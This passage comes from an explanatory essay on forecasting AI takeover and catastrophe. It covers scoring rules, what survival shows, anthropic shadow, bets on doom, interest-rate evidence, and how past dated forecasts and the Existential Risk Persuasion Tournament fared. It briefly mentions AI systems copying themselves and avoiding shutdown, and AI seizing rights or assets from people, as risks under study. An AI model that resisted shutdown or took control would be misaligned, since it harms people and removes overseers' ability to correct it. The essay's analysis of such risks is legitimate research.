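| Rising | 2% | 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% | 29% |

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think the risk of catastrophe is greatest around the time when AI takes over AI research, and falls if the resulting systems turn out to be safe or if people stop building them. On this view, a 10% risk in the coming year doesn't imply the 65% risk over ten years that a constant annual risk would.

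The probability of a catastrophe over a long period doesn't show how the risk is distributed across years. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study, the median participant in a group worried about AI gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that risk would be about 0.3% a year, but someone who expected nearly all of the danger in the late 2020s could have given the same answer.

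### Does a forecast agree with itself?

Splitting a forecast into parts can reveal contradictions. For a single deadline and a single set of conditions,

*P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover if superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(takeover if no superintelligence)*

If takeover requires a superintelligence, the last term is zero. It is then inconsistent to give a 5% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance of takeover by 2028, because takeover can't be more likely than superintelligence by the same date.

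The figures Christiano gave Patel can't be used directly in this formula, because he assumed no slowdown when he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence but not when he gave a 10% risk of takeover. Without a slowdown, his one-year risk of takeover should be at least 10%, and at most one in three if a takeover requires superintelligence.

His roughly even odds of a takeover within three years at full speed narrow the range. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the chance that it arrives within three years is about 70%. For the risk of takeover to be 50%, a superintelligence would then have to take over in about 71% of cases, which implies a risk of about 24% in the first year. If the chance of arrival within three years were instead 90%, with the first-year chance still one third, these figures would be 56% and 19%.

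Both results fall within the range, so Christiano's statements are compatible. A full-speed risk of 20% would become about 10% overall given an even chance of a slowdown that removed nearly all of the first year's risk. These calculations are reconstructions, not estimates he has given. They also ignore any delay between a superintelligence's arrival and its takeover. One that arrives in the eleventh month might not take over until the fourteenth, for example. Such delays would lower the one-year figure but hardly change the three-year one.

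Splitting a forecast into many steps can make the result too low. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must happen before a takeover and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives 26%, which is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People often estimate the steps separately instead. But an AI that has already automated research and escaped its developers' control is probably capable enough for the later steps too. If each of the last four steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 52%.

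Slight caution at each step can also make the final estimate much too low. If ten steps should each be given 98%, the combined probability is 82%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each one only 90% gets 35%. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Adding an independent route with a 20% chance raises an estimate of 26% to 41%.

Long chains can also make an estimate too high if they omit a necessary step, or if a detailed story makes an unlikely event feel likely. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people worried about AI gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help to predict the future. Estimating the total probability directly as well is a sensible precaution. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong, and forecasters can look for the error by checking each step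 in the chain.

### Why ordinary scoring fails

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher scores are better.

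| Forecast | Brier score if no catastrophe | Brier score if catastrophe | Logarithmic score if no catastrophe | Logarithmic score if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, their expected Brier score is

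*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

A forecaster's score on a single question is mostly luck, so forecasting sites use many questions. Good Judgment Open ranks people by their accuracy across whole collections of questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if events given that probability happen about a tenth of the time.

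Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Scores can be calculated only if it hasn't happened, and in that case a forecast of 1% scores better than one of 10%, and 0% scores better than both. Forecasters who care only about their score should therefore say 0% whatever they believe, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. Survivors could in principle score a forecast of a takeover that left them alive, but they would still have only one result.

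*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that feedback in this field is slow and that good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### What a year of survival shows

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in the coming year and another gives 10%. If the year passes safely, the result was 99% likely according to one and 90% likely according to the other. The evidence favours the lower forecast by

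0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

to 1. Someone who had considered the two forecasters equally credible should now be 52% confident in the lower forecast. If both continue to give the same yearly risk, the evidence builds up slowly:

| Safe years | Evidence for 1% a year over 10% a year | Confidence in 1%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 25 | 10.8 to 1 | 92% |

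Reaching 10 to 1 takes ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 24.2 years, which rounds up to 25 full years. If people are alive and in control in November 2027, that will hardly count against Christiano. Treating it as a refutation would be like rolling a ten-sided die once, not getting a 7, and concluding that the die has no 7.

Even 25 years may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that the higher forecast stays at 10% every year. If the second forecaster instead gives 10% for 2027 and agrees on 1% for each later year, the evidence stays at 1.1 to 1 however long people wait.

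Forecasts of the point of no return are even harder to test. Suppose one forecast gives a 1% chance that it passes during 2027 and another gives 10%, but only half of such cases would be visible by the end of the year. The chance of seeing nothing is then 99.5% on the first forecast and 95% on the second, so seeing nothing favors the first by only about 1.05 to 1.

The higher the annual risk a forecast gives, the faster safe years count against it. Four safe years are more than 10 times as likely under a forecast of 1% a year as under one of 50% a year. Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that in 2024 the campaigner Greg Colbourn put the arrival of AGI zero to five years away and gave about a 90% chance of doom if it arrived. A few safe years are serious evidence against a view like his.

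The parts of a forecast can also be much easier to test than the whole. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, while a sceptic puts it at 2%. If developers don't slow down and superintelligence fails to arrive, that favours the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1. If it does arrive, that favours Christiano by about 17 to 1, and people may still be alive to observe it.

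### Can survivors learn anything from surviving?

People can never observe their own extinction, so their survival may seem to be no evidence, in which case even the factor of 1.1 would be too generous. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) made an influential argument of this kind about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is the set of past events that nobody could find in their own history, because the events would have prevented them from existing.

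In a simple version of Ćirković and colleagues' model, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive in five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 worlds that still have people would have an eruption in their past, so survivors who estimated the chance from their history would put it at about 9%. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. The underestimate grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

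Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors of frequent eruptions do tend to find few of them in the record. But frequent eruptions also make survival unlikely, so survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and this exactly cancels the first effect.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods of a million years each and want to compare a true rate of one eruption in two periods with one in 11. People would have a 55% chance of surviving each period at the higher rate and a 92% chance at the lower rate. Over 11 periods, survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, however, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. Dividing 280 by 3.9 leaves odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. The geologists would get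 the same answer by counting eruptions and ignoring the danger to themselves.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. The Martian can use Earth's survival as evidence in the normal way. An Earthling who knows the same facts about eruptions has no reason to reach a different estimate.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* supports the same conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. Players who survive the first round and believe they learned nothing from it should be willing to switch guns for the second. A player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for one who keeps the same gun, so an observer would bet on the players who treat their survival as evidence.

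The same essay finds that the shadow still holds if people reason as though they were chosen at random from all observers at the same point in their planet's history. There is no obvious reason to choose that group over, say, everyone who ever lives. The shadow is still disputed, and *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that the main objections to it fail. But the roulette example is close to the situation with AI, and it is a good reason to count a safe year at its full value of 1.1 to 1.

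A much better reason not to rely on past survival is that the danger is new. Thomas notes that 200,000 years of human survival favor a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year over one of 7 in 100,000 a year by a factor of a million. That is excellent evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, but it is almost no evidence about superintelligence, which has never existed. Likewise, the safe years before 2027 barely count against a forecast whose danger begins in 2027.

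### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reward good forecasts without waiting for the event. The method divides people with strong track records into two independent groups and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth has the best chance of being paid by doing the same.

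The payments alone don't guarantee this. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. Each outcome is stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everybody knows that one participant will always do the serious work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too if they want to win.

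In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues also asked highly accurate forecasters to estimate how 13 government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the resulting ranking of policies looked reasonable in hindsight.

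The method works less well if forecasters expect the other group to be biased, because they then score better by copying the bias than by correcting it. This is a serious problem for AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. Forecasters could score well by answering 0.12% if they had to predict a panel of sceptics, or 20% if they had to predict a worried panel, even though at least one of those answers would be badly wrong.

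Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues propose large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help when the information is secret. METR's staff saw evidence at Anthropic that the company removed from the public report, and every outside forecaster would have missed it.

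### Questions about earlier events

Another approach is to ask which events before a catastrophe would change people's estimates of the risk. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

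The value of a question depends on how much its answer would change the forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of some reassuring event that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate must rise to 29.7%, because the average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 25%. The institute considers such a question about 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

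Questions from the interviews that would have answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This comparison is based on only eight people's judgments. Anyone can answer some of the best interview questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

Writing down conditional forecasts is useful because it commits forecasters in advance to how they will revise their estimates. If the reassuring event doesn't happen and the forecaster stays at 25%, others can ask why. But nobody can check whether 29.7% was the right number to move to, because it is also a probability of the final catastrophe.

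Even good questions may do little to reduce disagreement. The best question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

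Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. Experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems first took certain rights or assets from large numbers of people, for example by blocking 5% of a country's voters from an election. A commenter objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the danger. Both can be true, because the event would be a sign of a dangerous world even if it made that world somewhat safer. (Only four to six experts answered each of these questions.)

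The same problem affects forecasts about a pause. If governments would pause AI only when they were already alarmed, a forecaster might give a higher risk with a pause than without one and still believe that pausing helps. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. If nobody adopts the policy, nobody can observe the outcome, so they score the forecasts by comparing forecasters with each other.

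### Trusting people who were right before

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested whether accuracy on recent events could show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. It used the first 38 questions to resolve from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk, so it gave no reason to prefer high or low estimates.

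Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A person can build an excellent record on such questions by always predicting no change. That habit would also produce a low estimate of catastrophe, but the record provides no evidence about whether that estimate is right.

### Bets with payment in advance

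Yudkowsky couldn't have collected from Christiano after the end of the world. His bet with the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. The bet doesn't count the world as ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even if AI had taken control of every government but left people alive there.

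The bet works much like a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment. Doubling money over 13 years is equivalent to a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the same amount at 2% instead, he would have owed about $129 in 2030. On purely financial grounds, he should prefer the bet only if his expected repayment is lower than that, which means he must put the probability of doom at 35% or more. If his alternative were a loan at 5.5%, any probability above zero would be enough.

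This doesn't show that Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 35%. He commented that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 and was jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. The sum was also too small to reveal much about either man's beliefs.

In 2024, Vasco Grilo and Colbourn made a larger bet. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. The terms amount to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Commenters thought Colbourn could have borrowed more cheaply. He replied that he couldn't get a bank loan and that his main aim was to show how seriously he took the danger. Because Grilo might not be paid, he calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of full repayment.

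Colbourn made a similar bet with Caplan in 2026, for $250 up front against $500 plus inflation in 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) argues that pessimists who believed what they say would borrow as much as possible and enjoy their last years. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, though such a person might prefer to spend the time trying to prevent it. It has little force against a forecast of 10%. At a 10% risk of catastrophe before the loan is due, someone who borrows $10,000 for a year at 8% would repay $9,720 on average. That is an expected gain of $280, with a 90% chance of having to repay $10,800.

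People can avoid these difficulties by betting on an event that both sides would survive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, betting on such growth is attractive to people who give it more than a 20% chance, and betting against it is attractive to people who give it less.

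The bet's terms exclude a rebound from a recession and count only humans as people, however official statistics treat AI. But the bet tests explosive growth, not catastrophe. Rapid growth could go well, and the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky expects could come without unusual growth beforehand.

### What prices can reveal

Prediction markets face the problem that payment in advance was meant to solve, because a trader who bets on extinction could never spend the winnings. A contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2030 is therefore worthless. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2030 pays out in every future in which anyone can collect, so its price would be close to $1, less interest, whether traders believed the risk was 1% or 40%.

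Some markets exclude extinction. In Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong, and all bets are cancelled if everyone dies within two years of that automation. The price therefore reflects what traders expect if people survive, not how likely survival is. A market could instead pay pessimists in advance, but it would have to make sure that they repaid the money if people survived. Requiring enough collateral to guarantee repayment would deprive them of the use of the money, which was what made the bet worthwhile.

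Interest rates seem more promising because far more money is at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected powerful AI soon, real interest rates would be high whether they expected it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now. People who expect to die have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote, so they concluded that advanced AI was a long way off or investors were badly mistaken.

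Long-term interest rates reveal a lasting danger better than a brief one. If there is a 10% chance each year that nobody will be left to repay a loan, a lender has to charge about 11 percentage points more a year to break even. If the whole 10% risk falls in the coming year, the lender can spread a single increase of that size over a 30-year loan, which adds about 0.35 points a year. Ordinary market movements could easily hide that. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect decades of high risk. They are weak evidence about whether investors share Christiano's forecast, and one-year rates would be more informative.

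Economists also disagree about which way AI should move interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially when forecasters saw a release as a sign of faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

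An earlier version of the same study, with fewer releases, also found that yields fell but interpreted the fall differently, linking it to lower expectations of growth, among other possibilities. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summarised its answer to the title's question as "No".

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If Maresca is right, interest rates can be low even when AI is about to transform the economy, so low rates are at most weak evidence against a forecast of takeover within a year.

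## How have dated forecasts of catastrophe and of AI progress fared?

People predicted dates for technological catastrophes long before anyone predicted one for an AI takeover, and many of those dates have passed without a disaster. The deadlines for several forecasts of AI's abilities have also passed, and in recent years AI has often reached milestones sooner than careful forecasters expected.

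### Nuclear explosions by 1970

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 talk to American scientists, the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow predicted that if the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would accelerate, and China and several other countries would have nuclear bombs within six years. He called it a certainty that, in that case, some of these bombs would explode through accident, folly or madness "within, at the most, ten years."

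The economist Thomas Schelling remembered a simpler version of Snow's forecast in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). As he recalled it, Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. The warning appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*, and nobody seemed to find it extravagant.

No nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident during those ten years. In Snow's defense, a 1963 treaty partly met his condition by banning all tests except those underground. But the arms race he feared continued. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, well within his six years, though no other country had openly joined the nuclear powers by 1970.

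Snow reasoned that if enough countries make enough bombs, some will eventually explode. This is true of any risk that stays above a fixed level, but how soon it happens depends on the size of the risk. At a constant risk of 1% a year, it takes 69 years for an explosion to become more likely than not. For a 99% chance within ten years, the annual risk would have to be about 37%, and Snow gave no reason to think it was that high.

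The failure of his forecast shows that nuclear war was not certain, but the risk could still have been substantial. If the chance of nuclear war had been 50% a decade, the probability of avoiding one for the 45 years up to Schelling's lecture would have been only about 4%. At 10% a decade, it would have been 62%, but the chance of a war within a century would still be 65%.

Schelling gives much of the credit for those years to a taboo on using nuclear weapons. In 1953, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to get rid of it. By 1964, President Lyndon Johnson treated 19 years of restraint as something worth protecting. When the Soviet Union was losing its war in Afghanistan, using nuclear weapons there hardly came up. Schelling leaves open how much of this was achievement and how much was luck. Warnings like Snow's may have helped prevent what they predicted by strengthening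 the taboo.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the essay, in which he wrote that the technology would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He hoped that superintelligence would come first. Neither the technology nor the disaster arrived, though he had given a date only for the technology, not for extinction, and allowed that civilisation might go through several wars and recoveries before the end.

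He remembered a graph showing that the smallest objects people could manipulate would reach the scale of atoms around 2035. He set this trend aside because laboratories had recently moved single atoms, and preferred a date 25 years earlier. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, so people shouldn't give special weight to his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and accepts that a full list would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel still considers the nanotechnology forecast relevant, because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI and Yudkowsky devoted years of work to it.

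One critic replied that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that people who make large claims early will have mixed records, while those who never say anything bold avoid such failures. The critic thought Yudkowsky should influence which ideas people take seriously more than the exact probabilities they assign to them. I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion similarly deserved study long before anyone could estimate its probability. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but said that people now need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

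Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of takeoff, in which a small team with little computing power has a few deep insights and builds an AI that rewrites itself. That picture has aged badly, since progress has required enormous computing power. Garfinkel added that many researchers no longer found arguments for a sudden takeoff compelling. But four years later, Paul Christiano's forecast for the coming year described a takeoff that would be fast by his own 2018 test, so judging a forecast before its date can also go wrong.

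### A biological disaster by 2020

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties. All of them had to occur within six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

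In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, Rees says he fervently hoped to lose their bet. He argued that a rare disaster can wipe out many years of gradual progress, and that technology keeps increasing the damage a few people can do. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a virus. He also thought that people's estimates of the odds are distorted because pessimists seem responsible and optimists seem naive.

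COVID-19 killed far more than a million people within six months, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021, most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. Both men agreed to wait for better evidence.

Rees and Pinker later accepted a fixed rule, under which Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not (Ridley, *Wuhan wager*). They took the rule from a forecasting site (Pinker, *Betting men*, 2024). The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "no", so Pinker won.

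Pinker himself told Ridley in December 2024 that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. In June 2025, an advisory group convened by the WHO (2025) concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it left all hypotheses open, partly because China hadn't shared important data.

Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 1% chance that two agencies would endorse the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory. They were right, but they were predicting what officials would announce, not where the virus came from. Although Rees lost the bet, he was right about the kind of event, its size and its date if the virus did escape from a laboratory.

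### What a missed date shows

A missed date is evidence about the forecaster, and its strength depends on how confident they were. Suppose that among people who give a disaster a 90% chance, half are well calibrated and wrong 10% of the time, while the other half are overconfident and wrong 70% of the time. After one failed forecast, the probability that the forecaster is overconfident rises from 50% to about 88%.

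When a predicted event doesn't happen, that is much weaker evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance than against one who was certain. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 35% chance that none of them will. Snow's missed date is therefore a good reason to distrust claims of certainty, but it has little bearing on Christiano's 10%.

A missed date is usually weaker evidence about the danger than about the forecaster's judgment. Nuclear weapons could still destroy cities in 1971. The absence of advanced nanotechnology in 2010 counted against Yudkowsky's judgment but was hardly evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

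Rees reports Pinker's argument that predictions of doom are easy to make and have all proved false. Nobody would survive to see a prediction of human extinction come true, so people could only ever observe such predictions failing, although each safe year still counts a little against them. Pierre-Simon Laplace's crude rule gives an event a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. After 50 failed predictions of doom, the next would have a chance of about 2%, which is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the new danger. But the rule treats a computer bug in 1999 and a superintelligence as the same kind of event, so specific evidence about AI can justify a very different number.

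### A tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people about dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It collected many forecasts at once, avoiding the problem that critics can easily pick out the worst forecasts of well-known people. Some participants were superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and the others were experts. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

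The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median estimates were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
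| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The two groups disagreed most about the near future. The AI experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but about eight times for 2100. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is also very hard to reconcile with Christiano's 10% risk of takeover by late 2027, even though a takeover could leave most people alive. If only one takeover in a hundred led to extinction by 2030, his forecast would imply a 0.1% risk of extinction, a thousand times the superforecasters'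 estimate.

The estimates were low partly because many participants doubted advanced AI would arrive soon. In a later survey of some of the participants, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. Faster progress is therefore a good reason to raise these estimates, but most superforecasters would still have considered extinction unlikely. They argued, for example, that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

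The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave even lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other. They may have scored well because they knew each other's opinions, so the result is weak evidence that low estimates are correct.

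Despite the low probabilities, both groups of participants gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks.

### Why did forecasters underestimate AI?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had underestimated AI on four well-known tests:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
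|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by a factor of only about two to four, compared with about 65 if they were independent.

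The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the experts and superforecasters as equally accurate overall. The experts had expected more progress in both AI and climate technology, and in climate technology they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

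Participants' written arguments suggest some likely reasons why forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI, though the tournament doesn't establish the cause. Some thought that making models larger might stop working and that progress would then require new breakthroughs. Others pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had been poor, and they may have overcorrected for predictions that were too optimistic.

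The forecasters may also have erred by habitually expecting little change. That works well on most questions, as the success of the no-change rule showed, but individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended current trends. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than the trend rule.

Test scores can rise unevenly even when a model improves at a steady rate. Suppose the ratio of a model's right answers to its wrong ones doubles every six months. Starting at 10%, its score would rise to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. Someone who saw only the first two scores and expected another eight points every six months would predict a final score of 50% instead of 78%. The forecasts also closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so participants couldn't take into account the rush of investment that followed.

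The near-zero correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk was based on all the questions, not only those about AI. The experts, who did better on the AI questions, also considered AI much more dangerous than the other group did. But this is only one comparison between two groups, and the experts could be right about AI's progress and still be wrong about its dangers.

The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute has since created a panel of experts who forecast AI progress repeatedly. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can show whether forecasters change their minds when they are surprised.

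### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how likely it was that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In forecasts published in early 2022, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, AI systems scored high enough for a gold medal.

If Christiano's probability was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who had considered the two equally credible on such questions should now give Yudkowsky about a 67% chance of being the better guide. Christiano still did better than the superforecasters and about as well as the tournament's experts.

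The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed mainly about how much impact weaker systems would have before the most powerful ones arrived, and a gold medal in 2025 fits either view. A gradualist could conclude that progress was just faster than expected. AI had reached a silver medal standard in 2024, one point short of gold, which looks more like rapid progress than a sudden jump.

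Suppose a gold medal by 2025 had a 12% chance if takeoff will be fast and a 10% chance if it will be gradual. Someone who had put the probability of a fast takeoff at one in three should raise it to 37.5% after the medal is won. Using the full factor of two would raise it to 50%, but that would mistake skill at predicting AI progress in mathematics for knowledge of how takeoff will go.

### How the dates for AI 2027 moved

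Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on a scenario about the years up to 2026 that he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists chip export controls, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step among his successful predictions, and says that he also got many things wrong. The successes were chosen afterwards, so they don't show how often he was right, but they were specific predictions that few people were making at the time.

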